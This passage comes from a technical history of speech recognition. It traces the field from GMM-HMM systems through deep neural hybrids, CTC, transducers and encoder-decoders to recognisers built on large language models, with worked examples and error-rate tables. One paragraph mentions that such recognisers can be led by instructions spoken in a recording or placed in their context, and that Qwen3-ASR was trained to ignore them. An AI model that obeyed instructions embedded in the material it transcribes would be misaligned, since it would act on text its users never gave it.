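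*Feature Engineering in Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Conversational Speech Transcription* (Seide, Li and colleagues, 2011) investigated whether deep networks still needed the feature adjustments that engineers had developed for GMMs, such as compensating for differences in the length of speakers' vocal tracts. According to Hinton and colleagues, these adjustments helped shallow networks more than deep ones, presumably because the lower layers of a deep network learn something similar.

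### What had changed since the 1990s

Many researchers at first credited pretraining. But on Switchboard it lowered the word error rate by less than one percentage point, and Hinton and colleagues concluded in 2012 that most of the gain came from the neighbouring frames and the outputs for sounds in context. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) notes that networks with random starting weights had since matched the best results on several tasks. It describes modern systems as "quite similar to long-standing neural network acoustic modeling approaches", but with more computing power.

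A comparison of the hybrid that Renals and colleagues described in 1994 with the Switchboard system of 2011 supports this:

| | 1994 hybrid | 2011 hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Frames in the input | 9 | 11 |
| Hidden layers | 1 | 7 |
| Units per hidden layer | about 1,000 | 2,048 |
| Outputs | 69 | 9,304 |
| Weights | about 300,000 | about 45 million |
| Training speech | about 4 hours | 309 hours |

The newer network had about 150 times as many weights and 75 times as much training speech. Graphics processors, which do many calculations in parallel, made this feasible by speeding up training by a factor of 10 to 100. Researchers in the first wave had therefore found a good design long before anyone could build it at a useful size.

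### The joint paper of 2012

Hinton and colleagues, from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, wrote their paper to present the four groups' shared view. Its main table compares deep networks with GMMs on five tasks, one with two test sets. The figures are word error rates, except for Bing voice search, where they are the percentage of sentences with at least one error.

| Task | Hours of training speech | GMM, same speech | Deep network | GMM, larger training set |
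|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, first test set | 309 | 27.4 | 18.5 | 18.6 (2,000 hours) |
| Switchboard, second test set | 309 | 23.6 | 16.1 | 17.1 (2,000 hours) |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8 | 17.5 | – |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2 | 30.4 | – |
| Google voice input | 5,870 | – | 12.3 | 16.0 (far more than 5,870 hours) |
| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3 | 47.6 | – |

The neural network outperformed the GMM systems in every comparison, and that consistency across three laboratories and very different kinds of speech is more persuasive than any single result. All the researchers favoured the new method, but they compared it with their own laboratories' highly tuned GMM systems.

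The improvement was about 32% on Switchboard and 23% on Google voice input, but only 9% on YouTube and 7% on broadcast news. The GMM systems in the YouTube and broadcast news tests adapted to each speaker, while the Google voice input system and the Switchboard system trained on the same data as the network did not. Part of the gain on Switchboard may therefore have come from the network's ability to handle differences between speakers, which a GMM system with speaker adaptation could already do. The table is not enough to confirm this, because the tasks also differed in other ways, such as the size of the network.

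Speed was another concern, because a network uses nearly all its weights for every frame, while a GMM system can skip Gaussians that are obviously irrelevant. One network needed 1.6 seconds to process a second of speech, too slow for live use. Engineers cut this to 0.21 seconds by storing the weights less precisely and using special processor instructions, or to 0.066 seconds with a graphics processor.

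### The parts that stayed

In all these systems, the network took over just one job, scoring how well a frame fits a state. The rest of the recogniser remained in place:

- The HMM kept its states and transition probabilities.
- The groups of similar states for sounds in context came from a GMM system, as did the first labels for the training frames.
- The pronunciation dictionary still set the limits of the vocabulary.
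- The language model still relied on word counts.
- The Viterbi search still chose the words.

If AI means using a neural network, these recognisers became AI when engineers replaced the GMM with one, although most of their parts stayed the same. Waibel and colleagues had linked the network to models of intelligence, but Renals and colleagues called it a "probability estimator", which also describes the Gaussian mixtures it replaced.

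## How far a neural recogniser differs from a statistical one

A Gaussian mixture and a neural network can do the same job in a recogniser, and in the simplest case they also do the same calculation. This makes it hard to treat "statistical" and "neural" recognisers as two different kinds. But deep networks made far fewer errors than the mixtures they replaced, and several groups ran experiments to find out why.

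### From bell curves to a softmax layer

Suppose a recogniser has a single feature, *x*, and must work out which of several sounds a frame belongs to. In a Gaussian classifier, each sound *k* has a bell curve with its own mean μₖ, and all the curves have the same variance σ². Bayes' rule gives the probability of each sound, where exp(z) means e to the power of z:

P(k | x) = P(k) × exp(−(x − μₖ)² / 2σ²) / (the sum of this expression over all sounds)

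Multiplying out the square gives three terms:

−(x − μₖ)² / 2σ² = −x² / 2σ² + (μₖ / σ²) × x − μₖ² / 2σ²

The first of these is the same for every sound, so it cancels in the division. What remains is a weight times the input, plus a constant:

total for k = wₖ × x + bₖ, where wₖ = μₖ / σ² and bₖ = log P(k) − μₖ² / 2σ²

The probability of sound *k* is exp(total for k) divided by the sum of exp(total) over all sounds. A neural network's output layer uses the same formula to turn its totals into probabilities. Bridle (1990), in *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, called it "softmax" because it is a smooth version of picking the largest value. The derivation is the same with many features, as long as all sounds share one covariance, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

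Take two equally common sounds with means 0 and 2, a variance of 1, and a frame with *x* = 1.5.

- **Bell curves:** the heights at 1.5 are 0.130 for the first sound and 0.352 for the second. The second sound's probability is 0.352 / (0.130 + 0.352) = 0.73.
- **Softmax:** the weights are 0 and 2, and the constants are 0 and −2, leaving out log P(k), which is the same for both. The totals are 0 and 2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1. The second sound's probability is e¹ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73.

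One can also convert a softmax layer back into bell curves, but more than one set of curves fits. Curves with means 1 and 3 give the same probabilities for every value of *x* if the second sound makes up 88% of the frames. The softmax layer specifies the boundary between the sounds but not their location. A Gaussian model specifies both, which is why Wegmann and Gillick could use one to generate artificial speech frames. But to transcribe a recording, a recogniser only has to compare candidates for the same sound, and the class probabilities are enough for that.

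Real recognisers used several curves per state, each with its own variance. When the variances differ, the *x*² term no longer cancels, but a softmax layer can still match the result if it also receives *x*² as an input. For 39 features with separate variances, that makes 78 inputs. To represent a mixture of several curves, the layer has several outputs for the same state, and the program adds up their probabilities. *Integrating Gaussian mixtures into deep neural networks* describes such a design as a softmax layer with hidden variables.

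### The same result for whole recognisers

In the 2000s, some researchers proposed replacing the Gaussian HMM with a log-linear one, also called a hidden conditional random field. It scores states and transitions with weighted sums, as a softmax layer does, and turns the scores into probabilities only at the end, over all possible word sequences. It looked more flexible than the Gaussian HMM because its transition scores need not add up to 1 and it has no variances that must be positive.

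Heigold, Lehnen and colleagues (2008), in *On the Equivalence of Gaussian and Log-Linear HMMs*, proved that, despite this freedom, any log-linear HMM of the usual form has a Gaussian counterpart that gives every word sequence the same probability for a given recording. The proof moves scale factors from one part of the model to another. Suppose the scores for all possible sounds in some state add up to 5 instead of 1. Dividing them by 5 and multiplying every transition into that state by 5 leaves the score of every path unchanged. A similar adjustment makes the transitions out of each state add up to 1. It multiplies each transition by a factor for the state it enters and divides it by a factor for the state it leaves, so the factors cancel along the path.

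The researchers checked the conversion on a simpler problem, labelling the words of French hotel enquiries with their meanings. They trained a log-linear model on 13,000 sentences and converted it. The original and converted models made the same number of errors on those sentences, a rate of 9.3%.

The proof also shows how to remove the separate language weight, the factor of about 15 that made up for overconfident acoustic scores. A log-linear model can absorb this factor into its other parameters, and the resulting model can be converted back into a Gaussian HMM.

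Even if an equivalent Gaussian HMM exists, training may not find it. *Log-Linear Approach to Discriminative Training* (Schlüter, Heigold and Ney, 2008) lists reasons why results can differ in practice, including numerical problems, training that stops at a local optimum, and different training criteria. *On the equivalence of Gaussian HMM and Gaussian HMM-like hidden conditional random fields* (Heigold, Schlüter and Ney, 2007) had already attributed the published advantages of log-linear models to such effects rather than to better modelling of sound.

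Bridle made the link to neural networks more direct by treating the forward algorithm as a recurrent network, which he called an Alphanet. Each HMM state is a unit, and the transition probabilities are the weights between units. In the earlier three-frame example, states 1 and 2 had running totals of 0.12 and 0.06 after the second frame. At the third frame, the unit for state 2 computes a weighted sum, 0.12 × 0.4 + 0.06 × 1 = 0.108. It then multiplies this sum by the state's output density, 0.6, to get 0.0648, whereas an ordinary unit would map the sum into a fixed range. The last layer divides each word's score by the sum of all the words' scores. If the only other word scored 0.0216, the output for this one would be 0.0648 / 0.0864 = 0.75.

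Bridle conceded that such a network was "not very 'neural', but this is engineering, not biology". Backpropagation through an Alphanet has the same form as the backward pass of Baum–Welch training, with extra terms for the wrong words. In *An Input Output HMM Architecture*, Bengio and Frasconi combined the two traditions differently, building a recurrent network that resembled an HMM and training it with expectation-maximisation, of which Baum–Welch is a special case.

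### What training tries to achieve

Both kinds of model learn by adjusting their parameters to improve a score based on probability. Baum–Welch training maximises the probability of the sound given the words, whereas network training usually maximises the probability of the correct answer given the sound. It does this by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the network's output for the correct answer. If the second sound is the right answer in the example above, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31, and it would fall to 0 if the output rose to 1.

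Developers had also trained Gaussian recognisers in the second way, so this does not distinguish neural models from statistical ones. Bridle showed that minimising this loss is equivalent to maximum mutual information training, a form of discriminative training that IBM's researchers had applied to HMMs in 1986. He also tried it on a Gaussian classifier that used two resonances to distinguish ten vowels. Training moved the means away from the vowels' true averages, so the curves described the vowels less well but separated them better, and accuracy on new data rose from 68% to 78%.

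### What the hidden layers add

The equivalences above apply to models that work directly on the features of the sound. A deep network has several hidden layers before its softmax layer. One can still convert the softmax layer into bell curves, but those curves would describe features the network has learned.

Seide and colleagues interpret these layers in two ways. The first treats the whole network as a probability model, which makes it look like a larger statistical model. Each hidden unit stands for a yes-or-no event whose probability depends on the layer below. An exact calculation would have to sum over every combination of events, which is impossible for thousands of units, so the network passes on the probabilities instead. In the second interpretation, the hidden layers extract features, which engineers mostly had to design for Gaussian recognisers, and the last layer is an ordinary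 log-linear classifier.

Learned features can represent some patterns much more compactly than a Gaussian mixture, which combines bell curves. Hinton and colleagues give the example of points close to the surface of a sphere. A suitable model can describe them with only a few numbers, but a Gaussian mixture has to cover the surface patch by patch. The researchers expect speech to be similar because a speaker controls relatively few movements, even though a window of frames contains hundreds of numbers.

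The two kinds of model also use their training data differently. The Gaussian system that Seide and colleagues compared with their network had 40 curves for each of its 9,304 states. Baum–Welch training fits each state's curves only to the frames that the program assigns to that state, on average about two minutes of the 309 hours. About 26 million of the network's 45 million weights lie below the output layer, and frames from every sound help to train them. A unit that detects a rising resonance can therefore help to recognise many sounds.

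Separate parameters were easier to adapt to a new speaker. *Exploring Gaussian mixture model framework for speaker adaptation of deep neural network acoustic models* (2020) found that there was still no universal method for transferring all the adaptation techniques for Gaussian mixtures to networks.

### Neighbouring frames and depth

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Investigation of Deep Neural Networks (DNN) for Large Vocabulary Continuous Speech Recognition*, set out to discover where the improvement came from. On English and Mandarin tasks, their deep networks made 20 to 29% fewer errors than Gaussian systems with discriminative training. They then gave the networks only one frame at a time, as the Gaussian systems had. These are the word error rates on one set of English telephone calls:

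| Frame scorer | One frame | Eleven frames |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures, discriminative training | 43.4% | – |
| Network with one hidden layer | 44.8% | 39.7% |
| Network with five hidden layers | 42.6% | 31.2% |

With a single frame, the deep network was hardly better than the Gaussian mixtures, and on a second set of calls it was slightly worse. Pan and colleagues concluded that the wide window accounted for almost the entire gain, but their figures suggest that the gain came from combining the window with depth. Four extra layers reduced the error rate by 2.2 points when the network received one frame and by 8.5 points when it received eleven. The wider window also helped the deep network more than twice as much as the shallow one.

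The Gaussian column has a gap because neighbouring frames overlap and are highly correlated, which makes it hard to estimate a Gaussian for all eleven together. Engineers could compress the neighbouring frames into a few features first, but Seide and colleagues report that this helped Gaussian systems only about half as much as the extra frames helped a network with one hidden layer.

A larger network cannot make up for a lack of depth. When Seide and colleagues gave a network a single hidden layer of 16,000 units, it had more than three times as many weights as their seven-layer network. Its error rate was 22.1%, against 17.1% for the deeper one. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* confirms this with 2,100 hours of telephone speech. The Gaussian system there had an error rate of 26.9%, and the networks had these:

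| Hidden layers | 36 million parameters | 100 million | 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.8% | 24.6% | 24.3% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 20.6% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 20.6% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| 7 | 20.7% | 19.8% | 19.3% |

The smallest network with three layers clearly beat the largest with one, but going from five layers to seven brought no improvement. On another test set, all the single-layer networks did worse than the Gaussian system. So using a neural network did not by itself reliably improve results, even with plenty of data.

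The same paper allows a rough check on the common claim that neural networks benefit more than Gaussian systems from additional data. With 300 hours of speech, networks stopped improving at about 100 million parameters, where their error rate was 28% lower than the Gaussian system's. With 2,100 hours, they kept improving up to 400 million parameters, and the difference was 29%. More data made larger networks useful, though each increase in size helped less than the last. However, the Gaussian system improved at almost the same rate as the data grew. The larger collection had less accurate transcripts, so the comparison is imperfect.

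### Discriminative training and hand-made adjustments

Seide and colleagues also measured how much of the network's lead came from techniques that engineers could add to a Gaussian system. The table gives word error rates as they added one technique after another.

| Techniques so far | Gaussian mixtures | One hidden layer | Seven hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 24.1% | 17.0% |
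| Transformed features | 26.5% | 24.2% | 17.1% |
| Discriminative training | 23.6% | built in | built in |
| Correction for vocal tract length | 21.5% | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| Further adaptation to the speaker | 20.4% | 21.5% | 16.4% |

The deep network's lead over the Gaussian system fell from 11.7 points to 4.0, so two thirds of it came from problems that engineers already knew how to reduce by other means. The shallow network lost its lead altogether. Discriminative training contributed 2.9 points, a relative reduction of 11%. That is close to the 5 to 10% that *Why Deep Neural Network Works for Speech Recognition?* (2013) gives as the usual benefit of such training, and too little to explain the success of deep networks. The remaining 4-point lead still means about a fifth fewer errors, and the deep network needed much less manual work.

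### Deep networks with Gaussians on top

If the hidden layers matter and the type of output layer does not, a deep network should work just as well with Gaussian mixtures in place of its softmax layer. Bridle proposed something similar in 1990: putting a non-linear transformation before a Gaussian or HMM classifier and training everything together. In *A Gaussian Mixture Model Layer Jointly Optimized with Discriminative Features*, Variani, McDermott and Heigold (2015) tried the Gaussian mixture version at Google, training four models with about 54 million parameters each on 60 hours of Icelandic.

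The ordinary deep network, with a softmax output layer, had a word error rate of 16.1%, compared with 15.6% for the one with Gaussian mixtures on top. A network with one hidden layer had an error rate of 18.2%. Gaussian mixtures without hidden layers had an error rate of 71%, but the researchers warn that their training method suited such a model badly. On 3,000 hours of English, the softmax version did slightly better than the Gaussian version, at 11.7% against 12.0%, although the Gaussian version had not finished training.

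In another test on the Icelandic recordings, Variani and colleagues kept the hidden layers of a trained network fixed and trained only the Gaussian layer, which gave an error rate of 14.6%. When they trained all the layers together, the rate fell to 12.2%. The Gaussians evidently worked better with features the network had learned specifically for them.

Demuynck and Triefenbach took the opposite approach in *Porting concepts from DNNs back to GMMs* (2013). They kept ordinary Gaussians as the first layer and added further layers, parallel sub-models and shared parameters. Their system matched deep networks on TIMIT, a small collection of read sentences. Combining it with a deep network improved the results further, so the two systems did not make all the same mistakes.

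### Where definitions of AI draw the line

These intermediate models make it hard to define AI by method in a way that separates the old recognisers from the new.

| Frame scorer or recogniser | Presented as a neural network | Learns non-linear features in hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian HMM | no | no |
| Log-linear HMM | no | no |
| Alphanet | yes | no |
| Hybrid of 1994 | yes | yes |
| Deep network with Gaussian output | yes | yes |
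| Deep network with softmax output | yes | yes |

A definition based on neural networks counts the Alphanet as AI but not the Gaussian HMM, although both can contain the same numbers and give the same answers. It also doesn't specify how much of a recogniser must be neural. Hybrid recognisers kept the HMM alongside a neural network, and *End-to-End Training of a Neural HMM* (2023) reports that they were still giving competitive results.

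It is better to draw this line by requiring hidden layers that learn features. This requirement treats equivalent models alike, and it corresponds to the part of the network that reduced errors most. The difference is still one of degree, because the Gaussian systems also learned simple, linear features. Their "transformed features" came from a transformation that a program had estimated from data. Counting wrong words also cannot show why learning non-linear features should make a program intelligent, so the requirement would still need a separate argument for that.

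Neural and statistical recognisers both count as AI if the definition requires only learning from data, and neither does if it requires explicit rules or human-like processing. The experiments justify calling deep networks a much better statistical model of speech, but anyone who counts them as AI because they learn must also count earlier statistical recognisers such as Tangora and Sphinx.

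## 2006–2026: one network does the whole job

Hybrid recognisers still relied on an HMM, a pronunciation dictionary, word counts, and a GMM system that labelled the training frames. Over the next two decades, engineers learned to do without them all. An end-to-end recogniser is a single network trained to map sound directly to text. In many recognisers of 2025 and 2026, most of that network is a language model first built for general use.

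### Connectionist temporal classification

In 2006, Alex Graves and colleagues published connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that needs only the recording and its text, without labels for individual frames. For each frame, the network outputs a probability for every letter and for the blank, an extra symbol meaning that no new letter starts there. A fixed rule turns a string of frame labels into text by merging repeated labels and then deleting the blanks. With "–" as the blank, both "cc–aat" and "–caa–t" become "cat". Double letters need a blank between them, since "hel–lo" becomes "hello" but "hello" becomes "helo".

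Suppose someone says "no" in a recording of three frames, and the network outputs these probabilities:

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| – | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Five strings of labels collapse to "no":

- n n o scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126.
- n o o scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.126.
- – n o scores 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063.
- n – o scores 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168.
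- n o – scores 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.036.

The probability of "no" is their sum, 0.519. Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and Speech*, who still use CTC, give the general formula:

P(text | sound) = sum, over all label strings that collapse to the text, of P(label 1 | sound) × P(label 2 | sound) × …

An HMM also sums over every path that could have produced the recording, and the forward algorithm computes the sum for both models. But CTC has no transition probabilities, and its frame scores are already probabilities of labels given the sound, so it computes the probability of the text directly, without Bayes' rule.

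Training resembles Baum–Welch. In the example, strings with *n* in frame 2 account for 36% of the total, those with *o* for 31% and those with a blank for 32%. The training program moves the network's outputs for that frame from 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 towards these shares.

*Listen, Attend and Spell* (2015) points out a weakness in CTC, which treats the output labels as independent of one another, given the sound. For example, suppose a recording could equally well be "their" or "there", with one frame per letter. The fourth letter is *i* or *r* and the fifth is *r* or *e*, each with a probability of 0.5. CTC then gives each word a probability of only 0.25. The remaining 0.5 goes to "theie" and "ther", because the choice of the fifth letter cannot depend on the fourth. Developers usually correct this with a separate language model.

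### Transducers and attention

Graves's transducer, published in 2012, adds a second network that reads the text produced so far. At each step, the recogniser combines this network's output with the current frame and either writes a letter or outputs a blank, which here means "go to the next frame". For "no" in three frames, it might write *n*, output two blanks, write *o* and output a final blank. Training again sums over all six possible routes. After "thei", the second network makes *r* far more likely than *e*, which removes the problem with "their". A transducer can also write while the speaker is still talking, so the design remains useful for live captions. NVIDIA's *nemotron asr streaming*, a current recogniser for live speech, uses it.

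The attention-based encoder-decoder doesn't sum over paths at all. *Listen, Attend and Spell* applied it to whole transcripts, one character at a time. The recogniser works like this:

1. The encoder converts the frames into a shorter series of vectors, which are lists of numbers that describe the sound in its context.
2. To write the next character, the attention mechanism gives every vector a weight according to how relevant it is at this point. The weights add up to 1.
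3. It averages the vectors using these weights. If the weights are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the average consists mostly of the middle vector.
4. The decoder combines this average with the characters written so far, and outputs a probability for each possible next character.
5. The recogniser repeats steps 2 to 4 until the decoder outputs an end symbol.

The probability of a text is the product of these steps:

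P(text | sound) = P(1st character | sound) × P(2nd | 1st, sound) × P(3rd | 1st, 2nd, sound) × …

Without the sound, the decoder would be a language model, though unlike a trigram it uses everything from the beginning of the sentence. *Towards better decoding and language model integration in sequence to sequence models* (2016) describes the encoder as the part that does the acoustic modelling and the decoder as the part that spells. The old separation between acoustic and language models partly survives, but training adjusts both parts together to produce the right text. The attention mechanism can skip or repeat a passage because, unlike an HMM, it doesn't have to account for every frame in order.

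An encoder-decoder network handles every step from acoustic features to text, so a definition of AI based on neural networks no longer has to specify how much of a speech recogniser must be neural.

### Hybrids against end-to-end recognisers

The recogniser in *Listen, Attend and Spell* had a word error rate of 14.1% on Google voice searches, without a dictionary or a separate language model, while Google's best HMM hybrid had 8.0%. Two years later, Chiu, Sainath and colleagues (2017) reduced the error rate of this kind of recogniser from 9.2% to 5.6% in the Google paper *State-of-the-art Speech Recognition With Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, presented in 2018. They made a series of improvements, such as having the recogniser write pieces of words instead of single letters. Its error rate was now lower than the 6.7% of Google's best conventional system. On dictation, the new recogniser had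 4.1% and the conventional one 5%.

Lüscher, Beck and colleagues (2019), in *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech*, got the opposite result at RWTH Aachen University. They built both kinds of recogniser for LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings with an easier "clean" test set and a harder "other" one:

| Recogniser | Clean | Other |
|---|---|---|
| GMM system, adapted to speakers | 8.4% | 23.1% |
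| Hybrid with a recurrent network | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| The same with discriminative training | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| The same with a neural language model | 2.6% | 5.5% |
| Encoder-decoder alone | 4.4% | 13.5% |
| Encoder-decoder with a neural language model | 3.2% | 9.9% |

The amount of training speech is the most likely reason for the disagreement. Google had 12,500 hours and Aachen 960. When Lüscher and colleagues used only 100 hours, the gap widened, with word error rates on the clean set of 5.8% for a hybrid and 14.7% for an encoder-decoder. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the hybrid had a word-count language model and the encoder-decoder had none. Still, it makes sense that a hybrid does better with little training speech, since it starts with a dictionary and a list of speech sounds prepared by people, while an encoder-decoder has to learn English spelling from the transcripts.

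The Aachen team also deliberately avoided data augmentation, which alters recordings to make the training material more varied. In the same year, researchers at Google published SpecAugment, an augmentation method that hides random blocks of time and frequency during training. With it, an encoder-decoder reached error rates of 2.5% and 5.8% on the two test sets, close to the 2.3% and 5.0% of Aachen's best hybrid.

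End-to-end recognisers overtook hybrids by the end of 2017 at a company with thousands of hours of transcribed speech. On a public collection of under 1,000 hours, they had nearly caught up by 2019, so there was no single turning point. In January 2026, *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) called encoder-decoders and transducers "traditional".

The hybrid still gave the language model's score extra weight, as older recognisers had. Lüscher and colleagues used 11 to 13 times its natural weight, close to the factor of 15 in the recogniser from the 2007 textbook. In the encoder-decoder, the best weight was only about 0.5. An encoder-decoder multiplies only one probability per piece of a word, so it doesn't count nearly identical frames as separate evidence. It has also learned some English from the transcripts, so it depends less on a separate language model.

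### Learning from untranscribed speech

Transcribed speech is expensive, and most languages have little of it. *wav2vec 2.0*, published in 2020 by Alexei Baevski and colleagues at Facebook, first trained a network on recordings without any text. The training program hides parts of each recording, and the network has to pick the correct sound for each hidden point from a set that includes sounds from elsewhere in the recording. Doing this well requires learning which sounds tend to occur together. Developers then add an output layer and train the network with CTC on whatever transcripts they have. After training on 53,000 hours of untranscribed audiobooks, the network needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech to reach error rates of 4.8% and 8.2% on LibriSpeech, with the help of a separate language model.

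The method made the largest difference for small languages. West Frisian, for example, has about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) started with a successor to wav2vec 2.0 that was trained on 436,000 hours of speech in 128 languages. With only 5.5 hours of transcribed Frisian, they got a word error rate of 13.5% on volunteers' recordings.

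Developers still train encoders this way. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a simpler version. A fixed random calculation assigns each frame an entry in a table, and the network predicts the entries of the hidden frames. The table never changes during training, so it contains no knowledge of speech, and the network learns from the regularities in the recordings.

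### Whisper

To get more training data for OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, Alec Radford and colleagues collected 680,000 hours of recordings from the web that already had transcripts. The transcripts varied widely in quality, so the team filtered out the worst. The network is an ordinary encoder-decoder. Special symbols at the start of its output specify the language and whether to transcribe the speech or translate it into English, so one model can do several tasks.

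Radford and colleagues tested Whisper "zero-shot", meaning without using any test collection's own training recordings. On LibriSpeech's clean set it had an error rate of 2.7%, the same as a wav2vec 2.0 model that had trained on LibriSpeech. On a range of other English recordings, the wav2vec 2.0 model averaged 29.3% and Whisper averaged 12.8%. The older model had learned to transcribe audiobooks in particular, so its low error rate on LibriSpeech was a poor guide to how well it would transcribe a meeting or a telephone call. Since Whisper's design was unremarkable, the amount and variety of its training data probably made most of the difference.

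### Joining an encoder to a large language model

A large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network on which chatbots are built, has learned from a vast amount of text to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. *Federated Multilingual Speech-LLMs* (2026) calls combining a pretrained sound encoder with a pretrained LLM a "prominent recipe" for recognising speech in many languages. Its examples include Voxtral, which joins an encoder based on Whisper's to a language model of about 3 billion parameters.

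An LLM represents each token of its input as a vector. The encoder also produces vectors, but of a different length and with a different meaning, so developers put a small network, the adapter or projector, between the two. It learns to convert the encoder's vectors into ones that the LLM can process as if they were part of a written prompt. The LLM then writes the transcript one token at a time:

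P(text | sound, instruction, context) = product over all tokens of P(token | earlier tokens, sound, instruction, context)

This is the encoder-decoder formula with two additions. The instruction specifies the model's task, and the context can be any useful text, such as a list of names or what people said earlier.

### Qwen3-ASR step by step

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, which Alibaba's Qwen team released with open weights in January 2026, is a well-documented example. Shi and colleagues built it from an encoder with 300 million parameters, a projector and the language model Qwen3-1.7B. Ten seconds of speech pass through it as follows:

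1. The program computes 128 energy values for each frame, or about 1,000 frames in all.
2. The encoder shortens this series by a factor of eight, to 125 vectors. Each stands for 80 milliseconds.
3. The projector converts the vectors into the form that the language model needs.
4. The language model reads any context that the user has supplied, followed by the 125 vectors.
5. It writes the name of the language, then a marker, then the transcript. If it detects no speech, it writes "None" as the language and leaves the transcript empty.

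Training had four stages. The encoder first learned from about 40 million hours of speech, roughly sixty times as much as the first Whisper had. Other recognisers supplied the labels, because no team could transcribe that much by hand. In the second stage, the model processed 3 trillion tokens of sound, images and text. The third stage used a much smaller collection of speech in many languages to teach it the exact output format. The last stage was reinforcement learning on about 50,000 recordings, in which the model produced transcripts and training reinforced the better ones.

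Shi and colleagues do not explain how they scored these transcripts, but in the report on Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR, the main reward is 1 minus the word error rate. If three attempts at the same recording have error rates of 0%, 10% and 20%, their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0.8. Training then makes the attempt with the above-average reward more likely and the one with the below-average reward less likely. Discriminative training did something similar for HMMs.

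The Qwen team compared its model with Whisper-large-v3, a later version of Whisper. The Chinese figures measure errors in characters instead of words, and the results in the two rows marked with an asterisk come from the team's own test recordings.

| Test recordings | Whisper-large-v3 | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| English audiobooks, clean | 1.51% | 1.63% |
| English audiobooks, other | 3.97% | 3.38% |
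| English from the web | 9.76% | 8.45% |
| Mandarin meetings | 19.11% | 5.88% |
| Mandarin in extreme noise* | 63.17% | 16.17% |
| Conversation in 22 Chinese dialects* | 44.55% | 15.94% |
| Short recordings in 30 languages | 8.16% | 12.60% |

Shi and colleagues write that a model of this kind "first forms a high-level understanding of the audio signal" and then uses that understanding to transcribe it. The table doesn't test that explanation, because the two recognisers differ in training data as well as design. The Qwen model's lead is largest in Chinese, which together with English makes up most of its training speech. Across 30 languages it does worse than Whisper, even though it contains a multilingual LLM.

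### Recognisers that take instructions

A speech recogniser built on an LLM may follow instructions that it should only transcribe or use as background, such as the words "translate this into French" in a recording or its context. Shi and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-ASR to ignore instructions in its prompt, though it still uses names and terms from the prompt.

Alibaba's Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR, from October 2026, does accept instructions. A user can specify the languages to expect, supply the transcript of the conversation so far, and give two lists of likely words, one with a higher priority than the other. The training examples include some wrong or irrelevant context, so that the model learns to rely on the sound when the context conflicts with it. The model still uses CTC, in an auxiliary branch that produces a rough first transcript to help it use the word lists.

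Another instruction is to produce a polished transcript, without "um", repetitions or false starts. If someone says "on Tuesday, no, Wednesday", the polished version should be "on Wednesday". The recogniser then has to infer what the speaker meant to say, which goes slightly beyond strict transcription into speech understanding. Word error rate can assess this only if the reference transcript has been polished in the same way.

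NVIDIA released Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe in the same month. According to TrustList's *Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe 30B-A4B* (2026), the model joins an encoder to an LLM of about 30 billion parameters, and the prompt determines whether it transcribes, translates or answers questions about a recording.

Anyone who calls chatbots AI will find it hard to exclude these recognisers, because their largest part is the same kind of model. In Qwen3-ASR, that part also exists as a text model. This is a stronger reason to call speech recognition AI than the neural frame scorer of 2012 was. But the argument depends on what the model can do in general, and a recogniser may use very little of that ability to transcribe a sentence.

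### Was Pierce right?

Recognisers built on LLMs seem to confirm, belatedly, John Pierce's claim that transcribing general speech takes something like a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Testing this requires measuring how much the LLM contributes when everything else stays the same.

Schmitt and colleagues, also at RWTH Aachen, trained an encoder-decoder on 25,000 hours of English speech. They then replaced its decoder, which had been trained only on the transcripts, with an LLM trained on far more text. The error rate on their main test set was 5.93% with the original decoder, 5.94% with an LLM of 0.5 billion parameters and 5.80% with one of 1.5 billion. Training the smaller LLM version for longer didn't help. They also tried LLMs as separate language models alongside a CTC recogniser. Going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters made the LLM much better at predicting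 the transcripts, but reduced the error rate only from 5.84% to 5.73%.

These results count against Pierce's claim about intelligence, at least for speech similar to the training recordings. They don't show that knowledge of language is unnecessary, because a decoder can learn a great deal of English from the training transcripts, which contained some 260 million words if we assume LibriSpeech's rate of about 10 million words in 960 hours. In the earlier Aachen experiments, adding a neural language model to the hybrid removed about a third of its errors.

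On less familiar recordings, Schmitt and colleagues found that building the LLM into the recogniser worked better. The integrated system's average error rate on eight public test sets was 10.29%, against 11.06% for CTC with the same LLM as a separate scorer. The gains came mainly from kinds of speech missing from the training data. Both systems used an LLM, so the comparison doesn't show whether a recogniser needs one.

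The best evidence for Pierce comes from Frisian. Hao and colleagues gave the LLM GPT-5.1 the five best transcripts of each sentence from their recogniser, without the sound, and asked it to correct them. In one sentence, which means "There were only about twenty people at the information evening", all five candidates began with *de* instead of *der* and none contained *mar*, the word for "only". GPT-5.1 restored both. These are the word error rates for the whole test:

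| Method | Volunteers' recordings | Unpublished sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 13.5% | 21.1% |
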